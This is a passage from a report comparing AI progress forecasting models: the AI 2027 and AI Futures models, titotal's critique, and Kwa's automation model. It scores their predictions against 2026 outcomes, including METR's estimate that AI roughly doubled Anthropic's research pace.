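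The AI Futures Project reports in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that GATE's median parameters give AGI in 2034. That date is a projection in the sense used by epidemic modellers, because it depends on the world investing roughly as GATE's planner would. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future, and recommends using them to study general patterns. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists further simplifications. The model leaves out both data and technical progress outside AI, keeps the list of tasks in the economy fixed, and lets AI replace human labour in every task without robots or other equipment.

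### The AI 2027 models and titotal's critique

Both of these models depend on a guess about how much compute full automation takes, whereas the AI Futures Project started from METR's measurements. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, included two models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do the coding work of a company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The simpler model extended METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was then 15 minutes, until it reached the length that each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years of work, and his co-forecaster chose a month and a half. The model then moved the arrival date earlier to account for AI's help with research.

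In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, aimed mainly at the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave a weight of about 45% to a version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

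The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years. The starting time horizon does not appear in the sum. As titotal pointed out, an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach an infinite time horizon on the same date as one that could do 15-minute tasks.

The forecasters replied that a lower starting point should come with a slower first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI is, not on the date. They also defended the infinite time horizon, arguing that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. If such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point rise faster than an exponential.

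That argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is, and past data can't either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other was at a few months of work.

titotal then ran the model backwards. It implied that AI had sped up research by more than half since 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated a speed-up of 3% to 30%. The main cause was a mistake in the code. Lifland put the speed-up from AI at about 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 once superhuman coders existed. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is about 3.1. The forecasters had meant to average only the part above 1, that is 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a speed-up of about 1.9.

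Correcting the mistake made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. With the other corrections by critics and the forecasters, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected model also fitted the past much better when run backwards, but the forecasters attributed much of this to luck, since they had not made that check before publishing.

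The second model, which the forecasters preferred, began by fitting an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench. titotal found that the simulation never used the fitted curve, relying instead on dates the forecasters had chosen by judgment. The forecasters replied that the fit had informed their judgment, agreed that the write-up should have been clearer, and dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

They still disagree about whether to rely on such a model. titotal argues that a model with little theory or validation should not guide decisions, and that adding parameters when there are so few data points makes it worse. The forecasters answer that the alternative is unaided intuition, and that people who leave a factor out of the model end up adjusting for it without saying so. The nine-month mistake supports titotal's complaint that the forecasters had not checked the model against history. But titotal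 could find the mistake only because the forecasters had published their code, and nobody can check an intuition that way.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced these models in December 2025. With median parameters, the accelerating version of the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model predicted one in December 2031. Two years of the five-year difference come from AI speeding up research less in the new model before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model implicitly assumed that doubling research effort would permanently double the rate of software progress, without improvements becoming harder to find. Slower projected growth in compute and staff, the addition of experimental compute as an input, and new parameter estimates each added about a year. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, these changes to the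 model moved the forecasters' views more than new evidence did.

The new model covers three stages with the same equations throughout. Software efficiency S grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta}\; T\; X, \qquad E = C S$$

X is the rate at which researchers can run experiments, T is their research taste (their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), C is training compute and E is effective compute. As in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, β makes further gains harder to find.

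In the first stage AI automates coding, which raises X. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Several things limit the gain in X. Tasks substitute poorly for one another, so the ones AI can't do become a bottleneck. By default, doubling the coding labour raises its contribution only about 1.4-fold, because coders working in parallel get in each other's way. Experiments also need compute, which more coders can only partly replace. The stage ends with the "automated coder", an AI that, with no human programmers, could do a company's coding as productively as today's programmers would without AI.

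The second stage covers research taste. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, so each experiment the latter chooses is worth 3.7 times as much. AI's taste rises with effective compute, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste it surpasses. Progress is slow at first, because AI replaces only the worst researchers, and speeds up as everyone comes to rely on AI's taste. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all the research.

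The third stage is self-improvement. Coding is by then so cheap that experimental compute limits X. Suppose compute stays fixed and AI's taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. Then T is proportional to Sᵐ, and the growth rate of software is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\,m-\beta}$$

If m is greater than β, taste improves faster than the problems get harder, and each doubling takes less time than the last, even without more chips. With Lifland's parameters, this happens in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and further progress depends more on growth in compute. The median simulation takes about five years to go from the automated coder to superintelligence, which the forecasters define as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

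### A curve fit inside the mechanism

These equations need a value for the effective compute at which AI can automate all coding. That value cannot be derived from theory, so the forecasters estimate it by extending METR's trend. They first simulate past progress, assuming AI gave no help, to estimate effective compute on each date. They then replot METR's time horizons against effective compute instead of date, extend the curve to the time horizon they think an automated coder needs, and read off the effective compute.

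The model therefore combines a mechanistic account of how inputs and automation change effective compute with a fitted curve that determines how much effective compute is enough. Slower growth in compute or staff delays the date when developers reach that amount, which bends METR's straight line against time downward. Automation brings the date forward and bends the line upward.

Two guesses in the curve fit have a large effect on the date. The forecasters don't agree on the time horizon an automated coder needs. Lifland's estimate was about 130 years of human work, and a colleague who set his own figure lower agreed that 125 years was "complete overkill". The other guess is how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Let the first doubling take τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, and let each later one take d times as much as the one before it. Then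 n doublings take

$$\tau\,\frac{1 - d^{\,n}}{1 - d}$$

Going from four hours to about 130 working years takes 16 doublings. Suppose the first doubling needs 4.6 times as much effective compute, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, and effective compute grows tenfold a year with no speed-up from automation.

| Size of each doubling relative to the one before (d) | Time to reach 130 working years |
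|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4.1 years |
| 0.92 (the forecasters' median estimate) | 6.1 years |
| 1 (a plain exponential) | 10.6 years |
| 1.05 | 15.7 years |

METR's measurements cover too narrow a range to rule out any of these values. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing this one alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, found that using a plain exponential delayed the date in his version by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed that the time horizon doubled about every four months, as it had recently, the date became 2030.

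By August 2026 the builders had concluded that this anchor had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the compute requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They prefer uplift. The method extrapolates the doubling time of uplift minus one, so that an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling and 3 after the next. Uplift is closer to what is being forecast than a time horizon of 130 years is, but the method still extrapolates an output.

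### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, thought the AI Futures Model depended too much on the time horizon. In February 2026 he published a version without it, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters and two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

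$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log (C S) - \log E_{hac})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The first equation describes software progress, with research output as the product of its labour and compute terms. The second gives the share of AI research and development (R&D) tasks that AI has automated. Kwa took most of the values from other forecasting models and from asking colleagues, and calls them educated guesses.

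| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Algorithmic efficiency | Grows fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |
| f | Share of AI R&D tasks that AI has automated | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| α, ζ | Returns to labour and to compute | Add up to 0.8 to 1, with labour's part 12% to 35% of the total |
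| β | How quickly software improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| v | How quickly added capability automates more tasks | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E_hac | Effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |

The term L/(1 − f) represents people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. Kwa assumes that no amount of work on one task makes up for a shortage on another, so the human tasks always limit the pace of research. This assumption gives the lower limit in Davidson's calculation. When AI has automated 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. But labour has diminishing returns, so with α at 0.25, research output rises only to 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times its original level. At 99% automation, it rises to about 3.2 times that level.

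Compute contributes more to research output than labour does. With ζ at 0.65, compute that grows 2.6-fold a year for three years raises research output 6.4-fold. Growth in compute also adds more than growth in labour in Kwa's simulations.

Software progress speeds up only if research output grows faster than the difficulty of further gains, S^β, where S is the level of software. Suppose β is 0.5. In a year when compute grows 2.6-fold and human labour doubles, research output rises about 2.2-fold even without further automation. If software improves fivefold that year, the next percentage gain becomes about 2.2 times as hard to find, so growth stays steady. Around 2030, when compute is only doubling each year and staff numbers are growing by 10%, the same calculation gives steady software growth of about 2.6-fold a year. Any faster growth would have to come from automation.

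In the second equation, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v). Suppose 1/v is 2.5 and AI had automated 40% of tasks at the start of 2026. Reaching 99% would then take about 270,000 times as much effective compute. If software kept growing fivefold and compute 2.6-fold a year, developers would reach 99% in late 2030. They would reach it at the end of 2028 if 1/v were 1.5, and in late 2033 if it were 4.

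Kwa's full simulations, which draw every parameter from its range, give a median date of around 2032 for 99% automation. In most of them, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Software still grows more slowly than an exponential, so in this model automation does not fully overcome the rising difficulty. The result is most sensitive to β and v. Labour's share has little effect because compute and automated labour both grow quickly.

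Several assumptions make the forecast date later: AI never automates all the tasks, research taste has no separate role, and the model leaves out the accelerating time horizon. One assumption makes it earlier, which is that labour and compute can replace each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's formula implies that infinite compute would bring infinite progress even with a fixed staff. He argues that this hardly matters, since the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period.

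Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down. The agreement between models is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they share assumptions about compute growth and automation. Kwa's model is a simplification of the AI Futures Model, which borrowed from Davidson's. If one of the shared assumptions is wrong, all three models will be wrong together, like the epidemic models whose errors were strongly correlated.

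### Why the feedback is hard to test

Kwa would have liked to backtest his model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably not feasible. The main effect the model adds is automation, which was minimal before 2025. With α at 0.25, automating 5% of tasks would have raised research output by 1.3%, which is too small to detect given the uncertainty in estimates of algorithmic progress. Many different values of v and E_hac would fit those years equally well, just as an SIR model can fit early epidemic data with many different parameter values.

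The feedback may now be large enough to measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. They base this on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, and on its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In Kwa's equation, with α at 0.25, a 1.7-fold rise in research output requires AI to have automated about 88% of tasks. The share would be higher if some of the progress comes from training compute, which AI's research help doesn't speed up. In January 2026, Kwa had assumed 25% to 50%.

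Automation may have advanced much faster than he expected, or extra labour may be worth more than an exponent of 0.25 allows. The estimate of 1.7 may also be too high, since it describes one company and rests partly on a guess. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If automation has already reached 88%, most of the available speed-up from coding is still to come, because the labour for each remaining task doubles every time the human share halves. If extra labour is worth more, the same speed-up could have come from much less automation, and the remaining tasks would take longer to automate.

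Better measurements could distinguish these cases. Kwa suggests randomised trials that time researchers with and without AI, transcripts of real coding sessions, and tests of older models on the work that people now give to newer ones. Kokotajlo wanted a good study of coding uplift every six months, so that forecasters would have a trend to extrapolate.

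## How AI forecasts of each kind have turned out

Most of the AI forecasts described so far concern dates that have not arrived, but several include predictions for the years up to 2026, which can now be checked. No hub collected these forecasts at the time, so the record comes from people who later went back to old forecasts, often their own. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders against 18 months of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

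| Method | Forecast | Made | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input model | Biological anchors and Full Takeoff Model | 2020, 2023 | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year |
| Input model with feedback | AI Futures Model, most aggressive version | August 2026 | Under 4% chance that AI is speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026 | About 1.7-fold at Anthropic |
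| Output extrapolation | Cotra | January 2026 | 50% task time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 12 hours in February, about a working week in November |
| Trends and judgment | Todd | 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Survey | Median answer | About the start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
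| Survey | Median answer | About the start of 2025 | 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| Survey | Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a maths problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Nearly every miss in the table was too low, whatever the method.

### Effective compute and the date of AGI

Astral Codex Ten takes the figure of 10.7-fold growth a year from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which John Crox wrote using Epoch AI's data. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at the projected rate of 3.6-fold a year and about 140,000-fold at the actual rate.

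Cotra and Davidson came close on how much developers would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. They left out growth in the length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to add about 30% a year but which added 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall in their forecasts.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image classifiers. The study found that by 2019 the best classifier could match AlexNet, a 2012 system, with 44 times less computation, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to two to three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, which they can't do for transformative AI. If she had kept 16 months, her forecast would have had algorithms improving about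 1.7-fold a year, and about 70% of the error in her estimate of algorithmic progress would have remained. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress is much slower on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones.

In his report card, Crox also put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model without changing its equations, and the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. The part that failed was a small curve fit inside the mechanistic model, a past trend in algorithmic efficiency that Cotra had taken from the wrong kind of AI.

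But the rerun doesn't show that the model's structure is right. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2030 date matches what many people now expect, but that only compares the forecast with other people's opinions. Nobody has yet tested the step from effective compute to AGI, because AGI has not arrived.

The biological anchors model also had structural faults. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that it used single values for core trends instead of ranges, which made the result too confident. The model gave a chance below 10% to dates as early as today's median forecast. It also had no term for the computation an AI uses while answering a question, which developers began to increase sharply around 2024, when the task time horizon started to grow faster. Astral Codex Ten considers the effect too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude,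 but it was among the most important things to know for a forecast of the next two years.

Whitfill and colleagues also forecast growth that was too slow, but for a different reason. They started from a seven-month doubling time that was already out of date. Their main claim, that slower growth in compute will slow the growth of the time horizon, hasn't been tested yet because the slowdown they project begins around 2028.

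### The task time horizon in 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% task time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. At the long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year, Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon would have grown to somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up recently.

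METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. In March Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December. Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

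Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the leading models had a time horizon of about a working week in November, so Cotra's January median was too low. Her revised guess now looks too high, because 40 hours in November, doubling every 3.6 months, becomes a little over 50 by the end of December. The February estimate of 12 hours may have misled her. Barry's checks had shown that it fell to 7.2 hours without METR's public tasks, and 7.2 hours growing at the same pace reaches about 41 in nine months.

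METR's January 2026 revision gave three growth rates, fitted to models released since 2019, 2023 and 2024. The table extends Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes by one year at each rate and compares the results with a 40-hour week in November 2026.

| Forecast | Predicted time horizon | Error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3 hours | 2.9 too low |
| Trend since 2019 | 19 hours | 1.1 too low |
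| Trend since 2023 | 37 hours | 0.1 too low |
| Trend since 2024 | 93 hours | 1.2 too high |

The line fitted to models since 2023 was almost exactly right. But in January a forecaster had no way to know which of the three lines to use, and the forecasts they gave differed nearly fivefold after one year. The other two lines missed by about one doubling, which is roughly METR's uncertainty about a single model. November's suite also contained different tasks from January's, so part of any error could come from the measurement.

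Like Cotra, Todd often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. Progress stayed on the fast trend, so these forecasts were too low, as Cotra's were. His forecast for the 80% task time horizon did better. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, which it did in April. Todd predicted six hours, and in October he considered that on track. One scenario in *METR Time Horizons* had growth returning to a seven-month doubling time by the end of 2026, but METR's November figure showed no slowdown.

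In these cases, extrapolation went wrong when forecasters leaned toward an older, slower growth rate. They could have forecast 2026 correctly with a faster exponential trend.

### Panels, surveys and tournaments

In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a forecasting panel that includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He predicted faster progress than most of the panel, but his forecasts were still far too low. He expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had passed 50% by the end of 2025.

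Todd blames part of this on forecasters treating equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. When ability grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who treats the rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12% will expect benchmark scores to stay low for years.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Forecasts would have been good if they had assumed that anything the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

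By contrast, the median forecast in the survey that Epoch AI scored was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It was fairly close on two other tests and 20 points too low on Cybench. The FrontierMath forecasts are hard to reconcile. One group expected 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, who forecast later and was more bullish than most of his panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026. Whether forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics therefore depends on which group was asked and when.

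Every group greatly underestimated progress in research mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027, because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

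Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, describes a tournament in which the same people forecast both the inputs to AI and the outcome. Over four months of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about existential risk. The superforecasters' direct estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2070 was far lower than the estimate from a compute-based model run on their inputs. Nobody can score either forecast yet. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters were the group whose forecasts were most often too slow, though they may not be the same people.

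### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR made a measurement that tested both input models and trend lines. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. The staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

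METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

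METR's overall judgment that the pace has about doubled also rests on evidence that outsiders can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The attribution to AI is even weaker, because METR calls its guess of 80% substantially uncertain and thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Extending Anthropic's earlier trend would have predicted about half the progress that followed. An input model without feedback could have predicted the change only if compute had grown faster, but Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Forecasters who modeled the feedback expected it to be weak. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected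 a substantial acceleration.

Forecasters had seen signs of this earlier and discounted them. Anthropic's researchers reported in February that Opus 4.6 doubled their output, and later that Claude Mythos quadrupled it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted these figures because METR had once found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He preferred an estimate of 1.6 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* also gives 1.6 times for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2026, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

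In July, Kwa (2026) used a different method and got a higher figure. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but if the new code was as good as the old, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed.

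Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much more labour the November estimate implies. If training compute and algorithms each supply half the growth in effective compute, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double that growth on their own. Cotra uses a range of two to three, since nobody knows exactly how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Better algorithms need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Further gains also get harder to find, so she puts today's labour speed-up at perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

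If labour rose from 1.6 times its normal output in spring to ten times in autumn, AI's usefulness in research grew about sixfold in half a year. It is at least as likely that the spring estimate was too low, the autumn inference is too high, or both. For a 1.7-fold speed-up, Kwa's equation gives a similar answer, about eight times as much labour for each remaining human task, but it has the same general form as Cotra's.

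Even people with access to Anthropic's internal data disagreed about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said the speedup was significant but not yet a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold.

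Outside forecasters could not have seen most of this acceleration in public data. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Similarly, the doubling time in METR's public time-horizon trend was about the same in November as at the start of the year. A forecaster who extended that trend from early 2026 did well on public models without considering automation.

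### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The assessment immediately affected the AI Futures Project, whose forecast dates have moved later and then earlier. The rows of this table use different milestones and sometimes different people's parameters, so they show the direction of each change better than its size.

| When | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in August 2027 (Lifland's median) | – |
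| After critiques in 2025 | Superhuman coder in November 2029 (Lifland's median) | Corrections to code and assumptions |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder in December 2031 (median parameters) | New model |
| Spring 2026 | Takeoff about two years away (Kokotajlo's parameters, according to Todd) | – |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Updated forecast with new anchors |
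| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (all the forecasters) | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The forecasts moved later in 2025 almost entirely because the models were revised. Corrections added 27 months to Lifland's median without any new measurements. The new model added five years in December 2025, about three from changes to the equations and the other two from new estimates of input growth and the parameters.

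Changing the assumed curve can offset the effect of new data. Kokotajlo's forecast date moved five years later when he dropped the accelerating curve and four years earlier when he used the shorter recent doubling time, so his choice of curve affected the date about as much as the faster progress did.

The November revision came mainly from data. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, AI reaches that level when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They name METR's report as the largest single influence and read it as showing a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that figure below 4%.

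The update left the model's equations and parameter ranges unchanged and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those simulations is February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the dates later, because it rules out many simulations in which the feedback grows very fast.

This filtering keeps only the unusual simulations. If fewer than one in 25 simulations reach the observed speed-up, those that do share extreme parameter values. Those values may be correct, or an equation may be wrong, in which case the remaining simulations match the November observation for the wrong reason. The forecasters considered several explanations for their error and reached no firm conclusion.

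They also ran simpler projections. Extending recent growth in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. None of these projections includes further acceleration from automation. The forecasts range from February 2027 to mid-2028, which is narrow compared with the five-year shift caused by a change of model in December 2025, perhaps because every method now starts from the same recent acceleration.

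The return to 2027 doesn't show that the original model was right, since its date came partly from a coding error. The scenario itself has been more accurate. According to Todd, events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. By November, AI's contribution to research at Anthropic was about five months ahead of the scenario. Todd adds that the scenario described the future its writers considered most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast.

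### Benchmark trends against real work

In Naam's comparison with data from inside OpenAI and Google, by contrast, forecasts ran well ahead of AI's results on everyday research work. His ratios of 33 and 41, at an 80% success rate, compare the benchmark score with internal data for the same AI model. He also gives ratios for the leading model on 1 September 2026, whose converted time horizon of 26.7 hours was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that AI reliably completed tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

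One of Naam's three objections is that the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. There is evidence for this, since 26.7 hours is more than four times the six hours that Todd considered on track for the end of the year. But even six hours is about 30 times OpenAI's figure, close to the ratio Naam found when he matched the models.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data, without which outsiders can't check. A lead alone is unlikely to account for a factor of 33, since at a doubling every 3.6 months Anthropic would need to be about 18 months ahead.

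Impossible tasks could explain much more of the gap. Staff may give an AI work it cannot finish because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. If 15% of tasks are like this, the AI must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, and it can do that only on much shorter tasks. With METR's logistic curve and a slope of 0.6, the 80% time horizon falls tenfold. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no AI can reach 80% at any length. The 50% time horizon is much less sensitive, falling by a little under half when 15% of tasks are impossible. Comparing the companies' data with METR's at 50% would therefore be a better test of how much of the gap comes from the AI itself.

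That objection does little to explain Naam's finding that the gap is widening, unless staff gave the models more impossible tasks as the models improved. They may have, since people tend to try harder things with a better tool.

METR's November results also suggest that some of the gap is real. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as they had at designing evaluations. Reinforcement learning, which drove the gains in coding and mathematics, works less well where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the open-ended tasks and said that a fuller understanding will take much more work.

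The evidence so far is consistent with forecasters having underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated how quickly it would carry over to ordinary work. For models in which AI speeds up AI research, what matters is how quickly it carries over to research. If AI improves quickly at writing code for experiments but slowly at deciding which experiments to run, the tasks left to humans will limit how far progress can accelerate.

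### Why this record is weaker than a hub's

The European study of model structure scored 181,851 predictions from 47 models. The table at the start of this section has only seven rows, chosen because their results had been published. That is too few for a regression to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the forecaster, and one forecaster, Cotra, contributed to both the input record and the output record.

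The forecasts also have different targets. The biological anchors forecast covered effective compute and the date of transformative AI but gave no task time horizon for 2026, while Cotra's January forecast gave a time horizon and nothing about compute. Nobody asked both kinds of forecaster the same question on the same day, so we can't calculate a relative score like the hubs'. The outcomes are also less certain than a health agency's death counts, which may need correcting but are rarely uncertain by a factor of two in both directions.

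All the cases come from the same few years, when progress kept speeding up. Forecasters who tend to expect fast progress look skilled in such a period whatever method they use, which may be why Todd rated company leaders so highly. If progress slowed, the same people could rank last.

People also choose which forecasts to retell. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past predictions because he kept meeting the view that AI had been repeatedly over-hyped and that forecasters should correct for this. Ten years later, Todd made the opposite complaint in a title. Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Cotra publishes, had earlier argued that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, and asked experts to register their forecasts for the next two years. Without such a register, forecasters can pick the predictions that support their view.

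Scoring forecasts before their deadline also biases the results toward underestimates. A forecast for December 2026 that is too low is proven wrong as soon as AI passes it, perhaps in April, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until December is over. Todd wrote in October and Cotra revisited her forecast ten months early, so both could count underestimates but few overestimates. Todd's median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 looks too high, as does Cotra's revised guess of more than 100 hours, but neither could be counted as a miss when Todd wrote.

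## Whether the epidemic findings carry over to AI

Epidemiologists have scored millions of forecasts, while people forecasting AI progress have scored a handful, most of them chosen after the outcomes were known. The epidemic results are the largest body of evidence on whether to use mechanistic models or curve fitting, so it matters which of those results would hold for AI.

### Lessons that carry over

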